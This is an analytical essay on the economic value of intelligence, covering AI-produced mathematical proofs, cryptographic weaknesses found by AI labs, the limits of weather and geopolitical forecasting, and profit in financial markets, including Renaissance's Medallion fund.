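The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore can't be reversed, because a reverse map would have to send that one point back to two places. Anyone can check this by hand. A check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, appeared the same day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, a separate proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

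The Navier-Stokes problem took far more computing. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set AI agents to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

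Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a flow that breaks down, 88 hours after the first agents started. The public model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI's team and a rival team that included Alpöge both relied heavily on an existing strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Quanta Magazine describes as a radical departure from the methods most mathematicians were using.

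On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. According to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, some 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that none of the three had a computer-checkable proof. The low success rate is weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because 10,000 agents might solve a problem that the model couldn't solve from one prompt.

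The Riemann hypothesis states that the frequency of primes never differs much from what is expected. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the work towards a method that mathematicians had used on a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then did much of the work in areas where he had little expertise. On November 20 he released 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper.

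Such a proof could mislead people if it proved a slightly different statement or exploited a bug in the checker. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard library, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. On November 25, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

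Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. According to Noahpinion, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the much shorter Jacobian counterexample. People can now find out in a day whether a theorem is true, but understanding why still depends on scarce human attention.

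### What the answers were worth

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, which is the clearest price on any of these results. TVP World reports that a winner must publish in an approved outlet and then wait at least two years while other mathematicians examine the work. OpenAI does not plan to claim the money. Its agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, while solving Navier-Stokes, and 300 billion across all the problems they tried. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, Navier-Stokes alone cost $1.3 million and the whole effort cost $3 million, more than the prize would have covered. OpenAI writes that it released the proof to report on the progress of its models. Any payment it gets will come from customers who want the model rather than from people who use the theorem.

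People who have written about the results do not expect quick commercial use. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that the proof will bring no magical new technology and will not change many people's lives. The proof is very valuable to mathematicians because they had proved hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. Yates also thinks that mathematical knowledge is valuable in itself, as art is.

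The proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes "nothing at all" for cryptography, according to the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). Many people had expected it to matter because cryptography relies on large primes. Cryptographers need to know how common primes are, but the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives an estimate. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime. RSA, a widely used encryption method, needs primes of about 1,024 binary digits, and roughly one in 710 numbers of that size is prime. A program that tries random odd numbers will therefore test about 355 before it finds a prime. The Riemann hypothesis makes the estimate far more precise, but the program would still test about 355 numbers.

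The proof has so little practical effect partly because nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis. Engineers could act on it without a proof, and many mathematicians did. A proof is worth money mainly when it changes what someone does, so a surprising answer is usually worth more than a confirmation. But even a surprising answer may not change what people do. The breakdown in the Navier-Stokes equations needs a specially chosen force, and a real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so aircraft designers can go on using the equations as before.

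Some uses may come much later. Yates compares the Riemann hypothesis to the structure of the atom, which physicists studied before anyone had nuclear power. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem 81 years before RSA was published in 1977. Examples like these are a biased sample, because people remember the theorems that became useful and forget the rest. A long wait also makes a result worth less today. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar of benefit 80 years from now is worth about two cents.

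A defender of the scalar view could answer that an AI able to prove theorems could also look for their uses, so they would be applied sooner. That may well happen where the missing step is another idea. But RSA also needed cheap computers and networks carrying messages worth protecting, which a cleverer mathematician in 1896 could not have supplied. Noah Smith adds in Noahpinion that people will still have to tell AI which mathematics they want and why.

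### A limit on every method

Matrix multiplication is a better test of commercial value, because people already pay for the computing time it uses. According to NVIDIA (2026), it takes up most of the running time of many simulations in chemistry and materials science. The standard way to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns each takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into four blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level and the number of steps falls to about n^2.81.

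Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power of n the exponent of matrix multiplication, or ω. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371. The exponent must be at least 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

OpenAI's models lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 2.258 in September and to 2.25 (9/4) at the start of October. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof. It starts from polynomials, which are much easier to multiply than matrices because two polynomials with *a* coefficients each need only 2*a* − 1 multiplications. The proof measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a single polynomial multiplication. This quantity is at least *a*^(4/3) and at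 most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). For both bounds to hold when *a* is very large, 4/3 can't exceed 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

The same principle gives a bound of 2.3212 when applied to a construction that Strassen published in 1987. This alone improves on the bound of 2.371 that researchers had reached by refining a different construction. Strassen's construction had been in print for 39 years, but people lacked the idea needed to get this bound from it. This is good evidence that intelligence above that of the best mathematicians can still achieve a lot in this field.

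On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. Maier outlines the argument. Suppose that some method beat 9/4. It could then repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they became smaller than a separate theorem allows. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, which makes the steps for n = 1 million as follows if constant factors are ignored:

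| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 10^16.8 |
| Best known before September 2026 | 2.37 | 10^14.2 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 10^13.5 |
| What many had hoped for | 2 | 10^12 |

For n = 1 million, the new exponent cuts the count by a factor of about five, but leaves it about 32 times higher than many had hoped. No amount of intelligence can remove that gap in the exponent. OpenAI's paper also proves, with no hidden constants, that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. At n = 1 million, that is about 16 trillion, or 16 times the hoped-for trillion.

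Superintelligence could still get around the theorem by changing the problem. The bound applies to exact methods that work for every matrix and use only arithmetic on the entries. In practice, many matrices are mostly zeros, and many users would accept an approximate answer.

### Why constants decide what people use

An exponent describes how the work grows with n but leaves out a constant multiplier. If one method takes C·n^p steps and another takes D·n^q, with p smaller than q, the first is faster only when n is above (C/D)^(1/(q − p)). If a method with exponent 9/4 had a constant a million times Strassen's, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 60 billion rows, which have too many entries for any computer to store.

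The actual constants are also very large. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) turned OpenAI's abstract argument into an explicit algorithm and called it "galactic" for that reason. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that nobody intended to run the earlier record-holding algorithms either. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) presents a more practical method with an exponent of 2.8016, slightly below Strassen's 2.8073. It needs fewer operations than the standard method once n reaches about 1,000, but it might still not be faster on a real machine.

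A second breakthrough of October 2026 shows how far a theorem can be from practical use. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding methods for solving 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that every clause in a list holds. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats older ones. For one version of the problem, the threshold was 2^33858 clauses, which Majdoddin, working with Claude, reduced to about 2^420. Even the lower figure is about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

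Researchers at ETH Zurich made matrix multiplication up to 83 times faster on an Nvidia B300 chip with a method that does dozens of multiplications for every one it replaces. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) explains that the extra multiplications use four-bit numbers, which part of the chip handles very quickly. The method works with remainders, which can identify a number. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The same example appears as a puzzle in a Chinese arithmetic book at least 1,500 years old. The mathematics became useful for this purpose only when someone built a chip that suited it, as one would expect if ideas and hardware are complements.

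### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December a mathematical advance had immediate practical consequences. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, the news site The Record reported. According to the Financial Times, the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

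These findings matter even to people who never read proofs, because most encryption relies on an unproved belief that certain problems are hard. Proving that belief would change nothing, just as the Riemann proof changed nothing for RSA, but disproving it would force everyone who uses the affected algorithms to replace them.

The first economic effect is therefore a cost. Companies and governments have to find every system that uses the old algorithms, install new software and sometimes buy new hardware to regain the security they thought they had. This takes much longer than the mathematics. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, plan to finish switching only in the first half of 2027. On December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

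This result supports the scalar view more strongly than any other mathematical result of 2026. Someone who found a serious weakness and kept it secret could read other people's messages or forge their signatures, without a factory and with little help from anyone else. The power this would bring depends on how serious the weakness is and how quickly its targets change their systems. Changing them protects only future messages, because an attacker who has already copied encrypted files can keep them until someone finds a way to read them.

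## Forecasting weather and political events

Even the best possible forecast can turn out wrong, unlike a correct proof, which settles a question for good. Some error usually remains however well a forecaster reasons, and its size limits how far greater intelligence can improve forecasts.

### The error that remains

Suppose that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, given all the available information. One common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the stated probability. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected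 score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which nobody can get below with that information. The second term comes from the forecaster's mistake and is zero when q equals p. The person who said 0.6 was off by ten percentage points, yet perfect reasoning would improve the expected score by only 0.01.

New information can lower this floor. Suppose a poll splits such events into two equal groups, one with a 0.9 chance of happening and the other with a 0.5 chance. The average chance is still 0.7, but the best possible score falls by 0.04 to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. That is four times the improvement the person who said 0.6 could make by reasoning perfectly without the poll. The irreducible error therefore depends on what forecasters know, and a clever forecaster may think of running the poll.

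Information theory gives a more general version, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. Let X be what a forecaster can observe and Y what they want to predict. The uncertainty about Y then has two parts:

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

I(X;Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. C measures how much the forecaster has to keep track of. If all observations that lead to the same prediction are grouped together, C is the number of bits needed to specify which group the current observation belongs to. Predictive efficiency is the ratio of I(X;Y) to C, or how much uncertainty the forecaster removes for each bit they have to keep track of.

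This ratio can be very small. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins and then runs a lottery in which the chance of winning, in percent, equals the number of heads. The best forecast requires the number of heads, which takes about 4.4 bits to specify. But that number is usually close to 50, so it provides only about 0.007 bits of information about the lottery, an efficiency of less than 0.2 percent. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while the best forecast gives 0.2475. In a field like this, an expert could know far more than a novice but hardly ever do better. The expert's intelligence might still be valuable, because they could use it on another problem.

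### How chaos limits weather forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic, so errors in measuring its current state grow. If they double every d days and start at size e, they reach e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some size L, which happens after

t = d × log₂(L/e)

days. Halving the initial error therefore adds just one doubling time, d. If errors double every day, ten more days of useful forecasts require measurements 1,024 times as accurate.

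Under this formula, long forecasts require very accurate measurements, but there is no final limit, because someone could always measure more accurately. The mathematician and meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that a limit might exist. If errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less time than the one before. For example, if the first halving added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, even endless halving would add only ten days in total.

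Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the estimated limit of about two weeks for useful weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, although people usually credit Lorenz. Errors in the report's model doubled every five days. More recent work gives similar or slightly longer limits. One study found that reducing current initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

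Physical models forecast the weather by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and water. AI models learn from records of past weather, and now outperform physical models on many measures. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model GraphCast was more accurate than the European weather centre's main physical model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. The European centre began running its own AI model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent.

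General intelligence had little to do with these gains. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used can only forecast weather, and it has 36.7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, far fewer than a chatbot has. It was trained on a detailed reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015, which depended on decades of measurements. Its success suggests that physical models had not used all the useful information in those measurements, and it fits the idea in Noahpinion that AI can exploit regularities too complex for people to understand.

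### An attempt to get past two weeks

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit by searching for better starting points. They took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at one moment in 2020, ran GraphCast forward from it, and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. After up to 100 rounds on the first two days of weather, they extended the period by three days and continued.

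They did this for 732 starting times. The adjustments reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. The search could also adjust more than ten million numbers, so it might have found a starting state whose errors cancelled out GraphCast's own flaws. Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The adjusted states reduced the error four days ahead by 62 percent in GraphCast but only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. Part of that difference arises simply because Pangu-Weather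 can't use all the information that GraphCast takes in.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved about as much. This made the original result harder to interpret, because a better forecast isn't enough to tell whether the starting data or the model was at fault. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent, so the changes they kept are more likely to be real corrections to the data.

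Another reason for caution is that AI weather models may be more predictable than the real atmosphere, because they lack the very rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz thought would limit forecasts. Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and that small errors may matter less to large weather systems than people thought. Their answer is less convincing because the search had already used the weather that the forecasts had to match.

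The corrections also had little in common from one date to the next. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2 percent. Most of the improvement came from corrections specific to each date, which they found using later weather. A superintelligence forecasting in 2020 would have had to work out those corrections from the same satellites and weather stations as everyone else. Nobody knows whether those measurements contain enough information.

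### A prediction about political forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to meet a similar limit in politics. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their reasoning: forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error, and people are already close to it. In chess, they argue, human limitations left machines plenty of room to do better.

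The prediction can come true even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. AI might fail to beat people because it is still improving, or because nobody could do much better.

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, AI was clearly behind superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is a test that compares the two. In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model in the sample had 0.101. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, this gap of 0.02 would mean that the AI's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02.

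By July 2026 AI had almost closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, and AI had matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and more often require judgement about one-off events. On these, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to score better than the superforecasters' median forecast. Across both kinds, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large would often appear by chance between equally good forecasters.

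The humans in this comparison had made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is a good one because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

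Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price, which is already a forecast, and one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 11. Of those with enough market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. Market prices may already be about as accurate as forecasts can be, or the test may have too few questions to detect a small advantage.

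### Live contests against people

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season. From January to April 2026, it asked both groups 99 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether the American government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. As *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their performance on other questions, so that luck on these 99 would not affect which bots were chosen.

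For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that the professionals gave. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was 18 percent lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
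|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though there were only nine multiple-choice questions. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest lead that the result doesn't show.

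Adding more bots made the summer team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The weaker bots brought the average down, and averaging cancels out mistakes that differ between forecasters but not mistakes they share. A company that ran a million copies of one forecasting system might therefore gain little from averaging their answers.

Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot came third. In July, forecasters on the site gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a bot won it, the first AI to do so. With so few questions, luck plays a large part in the rankings. Only two humans and two bots from the spring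 top ten were in the top ten again when Astral Codex Ten checked midway through the summer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. As of December 2026, AI has caught up with trained human forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed them, and the human team was very slightly ahead in the latest Metaculus contest. These contests cover business, science and sport as well as politics, so they don't show whether AI is better or worse at elections in particular. The prediction was also unlikely to fail until now, because AI was behind human forecasters for most of the period.

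### Are people close to the floor?

The reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave is harder to test, because nobody can observe an event's true probability. Some old evidence seems to support them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study which found that the prediction markets of 2010 were only 3 percent better than simple statistical models at forecasting sport, and 6 percent better at forecasting films. These percentages compare the square root of the average squared error, a measure on which even a perfect forecaster may do only slightly better than an ignorant one. In the example with a 0.7 chance, someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, with a square root of 0.5. A perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, with a square root of 0.458, which is only 8 percent lower. An improvement of 3 percent could therefore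 be a large part of what was possible.

The Metaculus scores suggest that neither the professionals nor the bots forecast as well as possible. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities and score zero against each other on every question. But the margin of error in the spring contest implies that scores on individual questions typically differed from the average by about 18 points. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Since the two teams often disagreed substantially, at least one of them must have been reasoning imperfectly or missing information. It is unclear how much correcting this would improve forecasts, partly because the comparison can't detect mistakes that both teams made.

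More reasoning also still helped the bots in that contest. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight AI models, and the version that reasoned more before answering scored better every time. The people who built the bots tended to see the quality of research as the bottleneck, and Metaculus advised them to work on research more than on reasoning. If they are right, the next improvements will come mainly from better research.

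AI has an advantage here because it can look up information that people could find but rarely have time to look for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn about the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company that built the system, estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also notes that such systems still can't read some ordinary web pages, a flaw their makers can probably fix. It would therefore be surprising if AI stopped improving exactly at the human level. But AI can't look up information that doesn't exist yet, such as a decision that a president has not made.

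### What a better forecast is worth

Like a proof, a forecast is worth money only if someone acts on it. Suppose a storm would cause $100,000 of damage to a warehouse, and its owner can prevent this by moving the goods. Moving them makes sense if it costs less than the probability of the storm times $100,000. Let the true chance be 0.7, and compare an owner who believes 0.7 with one who believes 0.6:

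| Cost of moving the goods | Owner who believes 0.7 | Owner who believes 0.6 | Value of the better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Moves them | Moves them | $0 |
| $65,000 | Moves them | Leaves them | $5,000 |
| $80,000 | Leaves them | Leaves them | $0 |
| Nobody can move them | Leaves them | Leaves them | $0 |

The better forecast is worth money only when moving the goods costs between $60,000 and $70,000. In the last row, even certainty about the storm would be worth nothing to the owner. Forecasts and the ability to act on them are complements, so steady improvement in forecasting may add no value for years, then suddenly become valuable when someone finds a cheaper way to move goods.

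A small error can also matter much more than its score suggests. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between America and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. If 2.2 percent is right, a forecast of 1 percent adds only about 0.0001 to the expected squared error. But to a donor, the project is worth more than twice as much at 2.2 percent as at 1 percent. Even an accurate forecast has no effect on people who don't trust it. Alexander, whose movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty, did not change his mind, because he suspected that AI forecasters are less reliable on unusual questions like this one.

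People who have to choose between actions usually need to know how each action would change the outcome. A campaign manager, for example, has less use for the probability that the party will win an election than for an estimate of how much a particular advertisement would change that probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts among those that AI forecasters have not yet shown they can make. They are hard to check, because the manager either runs the advertisement or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. AI's record on ordinary questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well it can make the forecasts that would be worth most.

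For now, the clearest economic gain is that good forecasts have become cheap. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7 percent. A second AI system said 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. He estimated that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The savings in time and money make it worthwhile to get forecasts for thousands of smaller decisions, even if AI never becomes more accurate than the best human forecasters.

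Forecasters can also earn money by betting, without persuading anyone to act. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. To multiply its money by the same factor again, the system would have had to win more than $100 billion from other people. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and was now competing with others like it.

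## Financial markets

The AI system that won $2 million on Kalshi now has to compete with others like it, as anyone who trades shares, bonds or currencies must. Markets give the fast, clear feedback that rewards intelligence. Mukunda notes that the hedge fund Two Sigma says its computing power would rank among the world's top five supercomputer sites. But knowing that a share is too cheap is worth money only until other traders know it too.

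### Why some profit has to remain

In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that prices can't contain everything that research could reveal:

1. Research costs money.
2. If prices already contained everything that research could reveal, a trader who paid for research would gain nothing from it.
3. Nobody would then do research, so prices could not contain what it reveals.
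4. But if nobody did research, the first trader to do some would profit.

The market therefore settles at a point where only some traders do research, and their extra profit just covers its cost. Their trades move prices, so other people can infer part of what these traders know, but not all of it, because people also trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Someone who sees only a rising price can't be sure whether it reflects good news or a shortage of sellers.

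In the model, an asset's return is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε, which is irreducible error. When the market has settled,

Var(return, knowing only the price) / Var(return, knowing θ) = e^(2ac)

where Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, people who see only the price face a variance about 10.5 percent larger than researchers do. As research gets cheaper, the ratio approaches 1, so the price tells everyone nearly as much as the researchers know. The amount of unrelated trading doesn't appear in the formula. More of it makes research more profitable, which attracts researchers until prices are as informative as before.

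A small example shows how competition uses up the profit. Suppose a share is worth $1 more than its price, and the price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares bought. Traders who notice this all buy at once and pay the final price. Each buys the amount that maximizes their own profit, given what the others buy. A lone trader would buy 50,000 shares, which closes half the gap and earns $25,000. The table compares what equally able traders would earn from a fixed pool of $25,000 with what they would earn if their buying also narrows the gap.

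| Traders | Each one's share of a fixed $25,000 | Each one's earnings if buying narrows the gap | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 50 cents |
| 2 | $12,500 | $11,111 | 33 cents |
| 4 | $6,250 | $4,000 | 20 cents |
| 9 | $2,778 | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| 25 | $1,000 | $148 | 4 cents |

If finding the mistake costs each trader $1,000, a fixed pool of profit could support 25 traders. But their buying also corrects the price, which shrinks the profit, so only nine can cover their costs.

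Now suppose AI cuts the cost of research to $100 for everyone. About 30 traders can then cover their costs, and the gap shrinks to three cents. Each trader has better tools than before but earns only about $104, which leaves a profit of about $4 after research. A trader who was the only one to find the mistake would still earn $25,000. The return to intelligence in a market therefore depends mainly on how far a trader is ahead of the others.

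### The Medallion fund

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund is the best-known example of a lasting lead. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) puts its average return since March 1988 at 66.1 percent a year before fees and 39.9 percent after. Such returns are very unlikely to be luck. A 2007 Bloomberg profile noted that Medallion had not had a losing quarter since early 1999. The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared seeing the fund's figures to "the sun rising in the west" in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020).

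The fund has earned much more than the 1980 model would allow. At a 66.1 percent return, $10 billion earns $6.6 billion a year, or about $22 million for each of the firm's roughly 300 employees, which is surely far more than the research costs. The model assumes anyone can buy the same information at the same price, but Renaissance evidently has methods that rivals have been unable to copy or buy for more than three decades. A lead can therefore be very profitable for a long time.

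Renaissance has not been able to invest unlimited amounts of money at the same rate of return. According to Fortune (2024), Simons believed that the fund's algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) dates the removal to 2006. If $10 billion had stayed invested at 39.9 percent a year, it would have grown to more than $8 trillion in 20 years.

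The decision to pay out profits is good evidence that extra money would earn much less, because the investors are the firm's own employees. They would have little reason to take money out of a fund that earns 39.9 percent if they expected extra money to earn nearly as much. If Medallion's opportunities are worth $6.6 billion a year regardless of how much it invests, investing ten times as much would earn only 6.6 percent. The lone trader in the example has no use for extra money either, because buying all 100,000 shares would close the gap and leave no profit.

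Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, with much weaker results. In 2009 Medallion gained 41 percent after fees, while the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) lost money for the third year in a row, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010). In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent, while the funds for outside investors had double-digit losses. RIEF's assets shrank from nearly $36 billion at the start of that year to just under $20 billion in 2025. The fund gained 22.7 percent in 2024 and 12.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the latter according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

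This difference more likely arises because the funds work on different problems. A lack of talent can't easily explain it, since the funds belong to one firm, where 90 employees have PhDs in mathematics, physics and similar fields. Medallion trades rapidly in everything from soybean futures to French government bonds, so it probably profits from many small, brief pricing errors, each of which leaves room for only a little money. The outside funds need opportunities large enough for tens of billions of dollars, and Renaissance warns that some of their positions are hard to sell quickly without moving the price.
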